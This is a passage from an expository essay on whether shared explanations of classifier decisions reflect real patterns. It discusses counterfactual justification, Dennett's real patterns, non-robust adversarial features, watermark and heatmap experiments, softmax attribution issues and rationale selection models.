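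They illustrate the problem with the half-moons dataset, two crescents of points in a plane, one red and one blue. They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) with only three trees on 70% of the points, and it classified 98% of the rest correctly. But it also classified a small square pocket inside the blue area as red, although the pocket contained no red training point. For a nearby blue point, an existing explanation method returned a counterfactual example inside this pocket. If many explanations ended up there, they would share a rationale for "red" (the coordinates of the pocket) that fits no red point in the data.

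By their definition, a training example a justifies a counterfactual example e if the classifier f classifies a correctly and a continuous path leads from a to e without a change of class. Formally, the path is a continuous function h with h(0) = a, h(1) = e and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t from 0 to 1. No such path leads out of the pocket, so the counterfactual example is unjustified.

In practice, they replaced the path with a chain of sampled points that all receive the same class, each within a small distance of the next. They sampled points around each test input, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They then checked which of the points the classifier assigned to that other class had a chain to the training data. They also ran three existing explanation methods on the inputs for which more than a quarter of these points were unjustified.

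| Dataset and classifier | Inputs with unjustified points nearby | Average share of unjustified points | Justified counterfactuals for high-risk inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7% | 67–83% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16% | 84–100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 6% | 93–100% |
| Criminal recidivism, random forest | 81% | 27% | 94–98% |

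The forests in the table have 200 trees, so pockets also occur in forests much larger than the one with three trees. They are common, but the explanation methods avoid them more often than you would expect from the first two columns. On the recidivism data, at most 6% of the counterfactual examples were unjustified, even for the high-risk inputs. The worst result was on a fourth dataset, of iris flowers, where two of the methods produced unjustified examples 37% of the time. Laugel and colleagues suggest that some methods do better because they accept counterfactual examples further from the input, which are less likely to fall into a pocket.

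The test requires the training data and is feasible only when the data have few features, because it fills a region with sampled points. Some classifiers also pass automatically. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, so a straight line can connect any two points on the same side without crossing it. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest training example, and the class never changes along a straight line to that example. But this classifier also memorises labelling mistakes. If the training data contain one dog labelled "horse", the region around it becomes "horse", and every counterfactual example in that region counts as justified.

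A justified explanation is therefore supported by at least one training example, which is weaker support than even an association in the training sample would give. The criterion also can't detect dataset artefacts, because a counterfactual image of a horse with a watermark could easily be connected to the real horse images with watermarks.

### Real patterns

Philosophers have a more general account of when a pattern is really in the data. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks in what sense beliefs are real, starting with a simpler case. A computer program prints frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. The program also adds a different amount of noise to each frame.

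Someone sending a frame to another person can list all the dots, which takes 900 bits. If the frame has little noise, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. As noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until this description takes at least 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

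A system that can send any possible frame by name needs names 900 bits long, so calling one frame "F" and sending only that letter does not compress frames in general. Similarly, a classifier that memorises its training examples takes about as much information to describe as the list of labels it is supposed to summarise.

The criterion also works for classes. Suppose two people have the same 10,000 beer reviews, and one wants to send the other the labels. If half the reviews praise the look, each label takes one bit. If "ruby" is associated with the class as above, a code that uses the word saves about 0.008 bits per review, or 78 bits in total. Picking out one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, and stating the percentages takes a few more, so mentioning "ruby" makes the message shorter. With only 1,000 reviews, it would save about 8 bits, which is less than it takes to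 pick out the word. The same is true of a rare word that happens to occur in only five reviews, all of the same class, since it saves only about five bits. Compression therefore rules out many coincidences that would count as associations in the training sample.

Requiring a pattern to shorten the description of the data doesn't rule out dataset artefacts. The watermark shortens the description of the labels in PASCAL VOC, so it counts as a real pattern in that dataset. The philosopher of science McAllister describes a similar difficulty for the view that scientists use patterns in data as evidence of phenomena. Data contain many patterns but the world contains relatively few phenomena, so scientists need a way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon.

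Dennett accepts that several patterns can be real in the same data. In one of his examples, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and there may be no reason to call either wrong. Similarly, two accurate classifiers could have different class-level rationales that both reflect real patterns in the data.

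### Two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply Dennett's account to classifiers. They treat training as a search for real patterns, because a trained classifier is a compact rule that replaces a long list of inputs and labels. To deal with patterns like the watermark, they divide the real patterns in a dataset into those specific to its source and those also found in other sources.

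Their example is a neural network that detects breast cancer metastases in small images of lymph node tissue. The images come from two Dutch hospitals, which prepare and stain their slides differently. The network was trained only on images from Radboud University Medical Center. Its performance is the probability that it gives a random image with a metastasis a higher score than a random image without one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The network achieved 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on all 34,904 images from the other hospital, Canisius Wilhelmina.

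Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the network has learned patterns related to metastasis that both hospitals share, and patterns specific to Radboud. They point out that only the second figure is evidence that the network doesn't rely on how one hospital prepares its slides, since a network that did would do just as well on held-out slides from that hospital. They call even a correct answer on a held-out Radboud slide an accommodation rather than a prediction, because the slide contains the same patterns that determined the network's parameters in training.

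This is a convincing reason to separate held-out data from data from other sources. But the experiment doesn't identify the shared patterns, because the figures measure the accuracy of the whole network. Making the claim about a particular rationale, such as a certain shape of nucleus, would require comparing P(Y | T) with P(Y) in each hospital. The two hospitals could also share an artefact. Pizzochero and Ratti take no position on whether a pattern that recurs in every dataset is a cause, which is sensible given examples like the drain.

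They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each image from Canisius Wilhelmina was from its nearest training images in the network's internal representation. With ten neighbours, the median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it misclassified. The network was also less confident about the more distant images, even when it was right. Rationales for inputs far from the training data therefore deserve extra suspicion.

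### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Most of the patterns so far, including the artefacts, have been easy to recognise, but neural networks also use patterns that people can't see. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In a famous case, a change too small to notice led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such errors at first seemed to be a defect of the classifier.

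Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the errors often come from the data. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to every input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data distribution. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature is one that correlates with the label but loses this correlation, or even reverses it, under such changes. Since usefulness is a property of the data distribution, any useful feature is associated with the class on held-out data.

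They tested whether such features exist with a relabelling experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on a set of images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class at random, and change the image very slightly so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Label the changed image with the target class. A picture that still looks exactly like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images and labels only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

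The new training set looks like nonsense to a person, but the new classifier was right on 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Guessing would get 10% right, and ordinary training got 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the new classifier got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

In a harder version, the target class depended on the original class, so all dogs might become cats. A classifier that learned what dogs look like would then call real dogs cats. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet. It must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps it classify unchanged images.

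Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned how much of this comes from non-robust features, since the changes might also contain faint traces of robust ones. Goh estimated that these traces can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. They are a less plausible explanation for the harder version, in which the clearly visible features point to the wrong class.

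Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed a different sort of adversarial example. These don't fool other classifiers, and a new classifier can't learn anything useful from them, so they are classifier artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" to distinguish them from examples that exploit non-robust features. A person looking at the images presumably couldn't tell which sort reflects the data and which reflects only the classifier.

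### Buckner's argument for a theory of artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that non-robust features may predict a class without being real features of it, because a pattern can be an artefact rather than signal or noise. Buckner uses "artefact" for a pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument that processes it. For example, a lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light comes from, but the scene contains no such shape, and the flare's appearance depends on the lens.

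Buckner also gives a personal example. On a favourite cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest used to bring on a visual migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. This happened nowhere else during Buckner's time in the country, so the aura perfectly predicted being in that forest, even though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

An artefact in this sense differs from the classifier artefact defined earlier because it is associated with the class. It can pass a test on held-out data and, if the same instrument is used everywhere, on data from other sources too. It may disappear when the instrument changes, since another instrument could measure the same things without producing it.

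Some evidence suggests that non-robust features survive such a change. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images from the harder relabelling experiment. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that design. Ilyas and colleagues take this to mean that different networks learn similar non-robust features because the features are in the data. But neural networks have a lot in common, so the similarity could still come from the networks rather than the data.

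Buckner concludes that nobody yet knows whether non-robust features are artefacts, and proposes three ways to find out. The first is to classify these features and trace their origins. This worked for the checkerboard patterns in the output of early image generators. Researchers traced them to the step size of one operation in the network and could then reduce them.

Another way is triangulation, or looking for the same feature with methods that are as different as possible. Buckner admits that this is hard without some idea of the feature's origins, because one doesn't know which parts of the method to vary. The last way is to intervene on the feature. Taking medicine for the aura changes nothing about the forest, but if biologists could produce a particular protein fold by manipulating a feature that a network had found, this would be strong evidence that the feature is real. Intervention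 comes closest to testing the strongest claim on the ladder, though Buckner thinks it may be too much to require in every science.

Goh had already begun the classification in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), which described a type that mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. Buckner sees little reason for science to keep features of this type, since the robust part alone would work better. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this type can't explain their results, because a classifier trained on it in the relabelling experiment would not have done well on ordinary images.

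### Does a real pattern have to make sense to people?

There is a good case for requiring a class-level rationale to be recognisable to people. It is supposed to inform them about the class, and a pattern that nobody can recognise doesn't do this. Ilyas and colleagues write that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

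A deeper argument starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Buckner discusses. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so the data equally support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green". Data alone can't determine which patterns will continue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped what people find similar, because noticing patterns that do continue helped their ancestors. If Quine is right, the fact that people recognise a pattern is some evidence that it will hold elsewhere.

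One argument that a pattern can be real even if people cannot see it is that recognition depends heavily on the observer. Dennett notes that rewriting the dots of a noisy frame as a string of letters and digits makes the bars impossible to see, although the data are the same. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that people miss, and these "would be there all along". Buckner's example is that birds with four types of colour receptor can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks plain to most people.

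What people can recognise also isn't fixed. In experiments Buckner describes, participants did well above chance at guessing which labels a network would give to apparently meaningless images. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credit their commentators with finding ways to visualise some useful non-robust features.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the case where such patterns are real. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for classifiers that succeed through a feature like the watermark. Boge considers the opposite case, in which a network succeeds through features that generalise well but for which people have no concept. The features would then be genuine, and the problem would be that people don't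 understand them.

The second answer seems better as a definition. None of the four claims on the ladder refers to people, and recognisability is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the first three. Anyone can read a watermark, but it is a dataset artefact. Non-robust features are invisible to people but predict the class on held-out images. Some image classifiers also remain accurate when given only a scattered 5% of an image's pixels, which looks meaningless to people.

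Recognisability is still useful as evidence when data from other sources are missing. Someone who finds "mane" at the top of a list for horses knows from experience that horses elsewhere have manes too. Nobody has such experience with a non-robust feature, and the relabelling experiment doesn't make up for that lack, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Only data from another source can show whether the same features would still predict the class in photographs from that source.

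## Shared rationales created by the explanation method

Before comparing a class-level rationale with the data, one needs some reason to think it describes the classifier and not just the explanation method. The argument assumes this in premise 1, which is that each rationale shows what the classifier used to decide.

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is the horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It did very well on the PASCAL VOC test images, but its heatmaps for some horse photographs were brightest in the lower left corner, on the photographer's watermark. The watermarks had gone unnoticed in the collection of 9,963 images. This case, with its two watermark clusters, became the standard success story for aggregated explanations because the heatmaps had exposed a flaw that test accuracy could not.

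Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the flaw by changing the images. Cutting the watermark out of horse photographs weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Even without heatmaps, these experiments show that the classifier relied on the watermark. They do not show that the heatmaps highlighted it for that reason, because bright lettering with sharp edges might stand out in the heatmaps of any classifier.

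For the same kind of image, a neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider rather than the watermark, and removing the watermark hardly affected the network's decision. This counts against the suspicion. But the classifier that relied on the watermark had a very different design, so the heatmaps could differ for reasons unrelated to what each classifier had learned. A fairer comparison would keep the design the same and vary only whether the watermark is informative.

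### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe made this comparison in *Feature salience* (February 2026). They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark at the top of the image. In the second, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. They trained 25 small neural networks on each version and tested each network on all three. The table gives the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen dog image as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat image.

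| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row clearly used the watermark, since they did best when it was associated with dogs and much worse when it was equally common in both classes.

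Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients), two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Deconvolution, an older method that also works backwards from the output. They took the absolute value of every score and divided the average for the watermark's pixels by the average for all pixels. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's pixels scored no higher than average. For comparison, they also applied a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that involves no classifier.

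If the heatmaps reflected what the networks had learned about the watermark, the networks that relied on it should have by far the highest ratios. These are the averages for cat images with the watermark:

| Method | Trained with watermarks on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained with watermarks on half of each | Trained with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
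| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation (ε) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation (αβ) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The ratios were highest for the networks that had never encountered a watermark. Without the watermark, the same area had a ratio close to 1 in all cases.

Clark and colleagues summarise the results with R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor accounts for. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. The training data accounted for 8% to 31%, but mainly because the networks trained without watermarks had such high ratios. Between the two groups trained with watermarks, which differed only in whether the watermark was informative, the training data accounted for 2% or 3%.

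A network that relies on a watermark should react to it, so the large R² for the watermark's presence is not damaging by itself. Comparing networks by how much the watermark raises the ratio is more informative. With Integrated Gradients and cat images, the watermark raises the ratio by 0.78 for the networks that relied on it and by 0.69 for those trained with it on half of each class. The difference is in the right direction for all five methods, but it is too small to notice in a heatmap.

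### Brightness and the scale it is measured on

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how conspicuous a feature is in the test image. To find out what makes a feature conspicuous, they repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the new networks were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε variant of relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio, regardless of which images the networks were trained on. With Integrated Gradients, it also lowered the ratio for the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ variant still gave the watermark a disproportionately large share of the scores.

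The reversal occurs because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an average gradient. For example, if a linear classifier gives a pixel a weight of 0.1, and the pixel has brightness 0.9, its score against a baseline of zero is 0.09. On the reversed scale, the same pixel has the value 0.1 and an equivalent classifier gives it a weight of −0.1, so its score is −0.01. The picture and the decision are unchanged, but the absolute score is one ninth as large. A class-level rationale built from such scores can therefore depend on the convention used to store images.

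A companion experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these images achieved 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when lightness was no longer related to class. Darkness was as informative as brightness, so scores that reflect how informative a feature is should give lightness more weight in both dark and bright images. Four of the five methods instead gave it more weight in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave it more weight in both, and only for networks to which lightness was informative.

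### What appears when heatmaps are combined

The most important result for class-level rationales comes from combining heatmaps. For each version of the training data and each method, Clark and colleagues collected the heatmaps of 1,440 test images, all with the watermark, and used singular value decomposition to find the single pattern that accounts for the most variation among them. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern every time, even for networks trained without any watermarks, and it was often the most prominent structure. A summary of those networks' heatmaps would therefore show a watermark that the networks could not have learned to associate with either class.

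Because the cats had the watermark too, comparing the classes would show that this pattern is not specific to one of them. The comparison does not help when watermarks really are more common in one class. For example, someone might explain the decisions of a network trained without watermarks, using test images in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have one. Based on the published averages for Integrated Gradients, the mean ratio would be about 2.1 for dogs and 1.4 for cats, compared with 1.7 and 1.3 for a network that relies on the watermark. The class-level rationale for dogs would therefore feature the watermark more strongly for the network that never learned to use it.

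Randomly reassigning the class labels, as suggested earlier for premise 2, would not expose this, because the watermark is associated with dogs in these images. The shared rationale would match that association in the test data but still be wrong about why the network classifies an image as a dog.

### How far the result reaches

The heatmaps may be partly right to highlight the watermark. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when half of the test images had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark must have affected their output. A heatmap that highlights something that disturbs the network is arguably accurate, and the shared rationale would then be a classifier artefact. This argument is weaker for the networks trained with watermarks on half of each class, which did equally well with and without them. They might have used the watermark as a suppressor, but then one would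 expect their ratios to be higher than those of networks that had never encountered it, and they were lower. One could settle the matter by removing the watermark from each image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with horse photographs, and comparing the change in the output with the score.

Another limitation is the use of absolute values, which treats evidence for "dog" and evidence against it alike. A network that relies on the watermark should consistently give it positive scores for "dog", while in other networks positive and negative scores might cancel out over many images. Signed scores could therefore separate the networks better than the published ratios.

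Clark and colleagues also used only small networks, with three convolutional layers, and left the explanation methods at their default settings. They acknowledge that other designs may behave differently. The ratio compares the watermark with the average pixel, so the cats and dogs themselves may have scored just as high.

Finally, the watermark was always easy to see. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a useful extension, varying the size of the lettering. As long as the classifier uses the watermark, a good heatmap shouldn't depend on how visible the lettering is. An inconspicuous but informative cue would be the hardest case for the methods Clark and colleagues tested, and perhaps the most important one for a scientist.

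There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond watermarks. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes two-class classifiers that relied mainly on the features of one class and presumably assigned an image to the other when those features were absent. The heatmaps for that other class still looked valid because they highlighted the expected object, so a class-level rationale for it would have seemed sensible but been wrong. A further test, which disturbed the highlighted pixels and measured the effect on the output, did not confirm that these pixels mattered.

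### Explaining a classifier that has learned nothing

Another way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a classifier that hasn't learned any real relation between images and labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests. Weight randomisation replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. Label randomisation shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. If the heatmaps stay the same after either change, they can't be evidence of what the original network learned about the classes.

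The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps did not change even when every layer was random.

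The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the heatmaps stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers were randomised. The correlation for signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This makes the watermark study's use of absolute values more of a concern, since it discards the sign, which is the part of the score that depends most on the network.

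Adebayo and colleagues give two reasons why a random network can produce a sensible-looking heatmap. First, methods such as Integrated Gradients roughly multiply the input by the gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit always appears. Second, convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's nearby responses are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and different at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is random.

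Photographs of the same class often contain similar shapes, so the heatmaps of an untrained network could resemble one another more within a class than between classes. Premise 2 would then hold for a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart.

Later work disputes how much the checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good heatmap for a trained network and a meaningless one for a random network may both highlight it. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, the heatmaps of trained networks highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network, and even guided backpropagation passed the check.

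Binder and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, raised another objection in 2023. As Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) summarise it in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, randomising a network tends to preserve the scale of its internal activations, so even a good method can be expected to produce heatmaps with some similarity. Walter and colleagues conclude that the check should be used only to compare variants of the same method, not to rank different methods.

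Both objections seem right, but they mostly guard against failing a method unfairly. A class-level rationale still needs a control before it can be safely interpreted. Computing the same summary for an untrained network on the same images takes little effort and shows how much of the pattern would appear without training.

### Features that belong to other images

Plain gradients passed the checks of Adebayo and colleagues but can be misleading in a different way. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made each image by stacking two blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other a square pattern that was the same for both classes. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

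Networks trained on these images classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks evidently relied on the digit alone. But the gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that always had the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

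A gradient highlights the places where informative features occur in other images of the dataset, as well as in the image at hand. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, and they proved that it happens in a simplified setting where each input consists of d blocks. The informative block can be any of the first d/2, and all the other blocks contain only noise. For an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer, the gradient has the same positive size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. It therefore excludes the blocks that are never informative, but doesn't show which block matters in a particular input.

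This can make rationales look far more alike than they are. If each input has ten blocks, and only one of a fixed set of five is informative in any given input, the correct rationale is that single block. Two inputs share it with probability 1/5, so the mean Jaccard overlap is 0.2. With leakage, every rationale consists of the same five blocks and the overlap is 1. Inputs that should form five clusters then appear to share one rationale. The union of the rationales is still correct, because each of the five blocks is informative for some input in the class. A class-level rationale can therefore correctly show where the information is in the dataset even when most of the individual rationales are wrong.

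Leakage may also affect ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues trained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever the researchers kept less than 40% of each image. In networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, however, the gradients did highlight the more useful pixels and largely left out the square pattern in the two-block images. Shah and colleagues do not know why. Their main analysis covers only plain gradients, so it is less clear how much leakage occurs in other methods.

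### Evidence that counts for every class

Heatmaps can also mix up the evidence for different classes. A neural network usually computes a number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. People nevertheless tend to explain the logit of one class, because a probability close to 1 hardly responds to small changes in the input.

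Suppose a classifier chooses between "coffee mug" and "beer glass". The body of the vessel adds 5 to both logits, and a handle adds 1 to the logit for "coffee mug". A picture of a mug then has logits of 6 and 5, and the probability of "coffee mug" is 0.73. An explanation of the "coffee mug" logit gives the body five times as much credit as the handle. But only the handle affects the choice, because removing the body would leave the probability at 0.73, while removing the handle would lower it to 0.5.

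*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered to add the same amount, computed from one of its inner layers, to every logit. The predictions did not change, but heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image. In a classifier altered this way, every class could share a rationale that had no effect on any decision. Class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, mostly have the same problem, as Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax*.

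Heatmaps for different classes can also overlap in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed heatmaps for the two classes that a network considered most likely for the same image, and measured how much the top 5% of pixels in each overlapped. Two random selections would share about 5% of their pixels. The researchers required only that the median overlap be significantly below 50%, but Grad-CAM often failed to meet this standard in tests of four networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Some overlap is reasonable, because the two most likely classes may be dog breeds that share most of their features. But *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that heatmaps become less useful to people as the highlighted regions for two classes become more alike.

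A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, traces unspecific heatmaps largely to the use of logits and offers a correction. Walter and colleagues described it in the paper's first version as a procedure in three steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for each of several classes on the same image.
2. At every pixel, apply the softmax function to the scores for the different classes. This gives the class of interest a share of the pixel.
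3. Keep the pixel only if this share is clearly above the share it would have if all classes were equal, and multiply its original score by the share.

Guided backpropagation originally produced almost identical heatmaps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass". After the correction, the mug heatmap emphasised the handle and the beer glass heatmap emphasised the shape of the glass.

In a more systematic test, Walter and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and measured how much of the heatmap for each class fell on the photograph of that class. Chance would give 0.25. For one common network, the correction raised the figure from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation and from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients. The final version of the paper reports improvements of up to a factor of two for 18 explanation methods and seven network designs. The first version reports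 much smaller gains on ordinary scenes with several objects. In a test that restores the highest-scoring pixels of a blurred image first, the correction barely helped one network and made several results worse for another. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the test, which gives higher scores to heatmaps that highlight the whole object.

Williamson and colleagues correct Grad-CAM differently, by removing the part of a class's gradient shared with the classes the network most often confuses it with. Walter and colleagues object to pure contrasts of this kind because they lose features that a few related classes legitimately share. In either case, the rationale depends on which classes are being compared. For example, a handle distinguishes a mug from a beer glass, but the body of the mug is enough to distinguish it from a horse.

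A class-level rationale should state which other classes it distinguishes the class from. Chang and colleagues already include such a comparison in their definition of what it means for a word to belong to a class. An average of uncorrected heatmaps may consist largely of features that the classifier counts equally in favour of every class. One can check for this by averaging the heatmaps for a different class on the same images. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, has a catalogue of evaluation methods that includes several variants of this check, such as comparing the most likely class with the least likely or a random one.

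### Reasons written by a language model

*Don't be fooled* (2023) calls an explanation method class-dependent if it needs the class to compute its scores, and names SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM as examples. A language model that has to justify a given label depends on the class in a similar way, but it is much less constrained because it can produce any wording, including wording that has little to do with the input.

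Suppose a classifier labels beer reviews, and a language model receives each review with its label and writes a sentence explaining the label. Many of the sentences for "liked the look" may mention an attractive colour. The language model could have found this in the reviews, or it could have written what people typically say about a good-looking beer, which it can do without reading the review. In the extreme case, the label determines the entire sentence. The sentences would then pass a test that shuffles the labels afterwards, just as the punctuation marks in the earlier example would.

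The labels have to be changed before the language model writes its reasons. For example, a researcher could give it 100 reviews that praise the look and 100 that criticise it, all labelled "liked the look". If 60 reasons in the first group and only 5 in the second mention an attractive colour, that phrase depends mostly on the reviews. If the numbers are 60 and 55, the phrase comes mostly from the language model's response to the label. An even simpler control would be to give the language model the label without a review and ask for a reason.

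Even if the wording of the rationales depended on the reviews, that would not be enough to establish premise 1. The language model in this example has access to the classifier's label but not to its computations, so it might correctly point out that a reviewer praises the colour when the classifier had responded to the name of the brewery. This gap may be smaller if the same language model classifies the review and writes the reason, but a reason written after the decision can still be a plausible justification instead of a record of how the model reached that decision. To test whether the praise of colour affected the label, one would have to remove it from the review and check whether the label changes.

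## Shared rationales created by the way they are selected

Even if every word in a rationale comes from the text, the selection method alone may make the rationales of a class alike. Premise 3 of the argument assumes that this does not happen. The clearest violation is the punctuation code that Chang and colleagues describe, in which the rationale is a comma for every text of one class and a full stop for every text of the other. The mean Jaccard overlap is then 1 within each class and 0 between the classes, the strongest sharing possible, although neither mark is evidence for a class.

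### Why training permits a code

Lei and colleagues train the selector and the predictor together to make accurate predictions. In the usual version for classification, this amounts to looking for rationales Z that have the highest mutual information with the class Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the rationale, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the selector can distinguish the classes, the punctuation code removes all the uncertainty and scores 1 bit, so no phrase about a beer's colour can score higher.

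*Learning to Explain* (2018) applies the same objective to explaining an existing classifier. It interprets the best selection as the one that allows the shortest coded message, on average, for the classifier's output, but the objective does not require this message to consist of evidence.

Rewarding short rationales makes the problem worse. Under the formula of Lei and colleagues, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" incurs a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, because it has six words and two ends, while a comma incurs only λ₁ + 2λ₂. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a more general result. If the input determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector can encode the class by keeping at most one feature of each input. If the penalty also grows with the number of features kept, training pushes the selector toward such a code. The selector can also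 encode how uncertain the class is. For example, it can keep any one of the 140 words in a 140-word review, and each could stand for a different probability.

*The Explanation Game* (2020) explains that older feature selection methods choose one set of features during training and permanently delete the rest, while a rationale model chooses again for every input. Only the rationale model's choice can therefore depend on the input's class.

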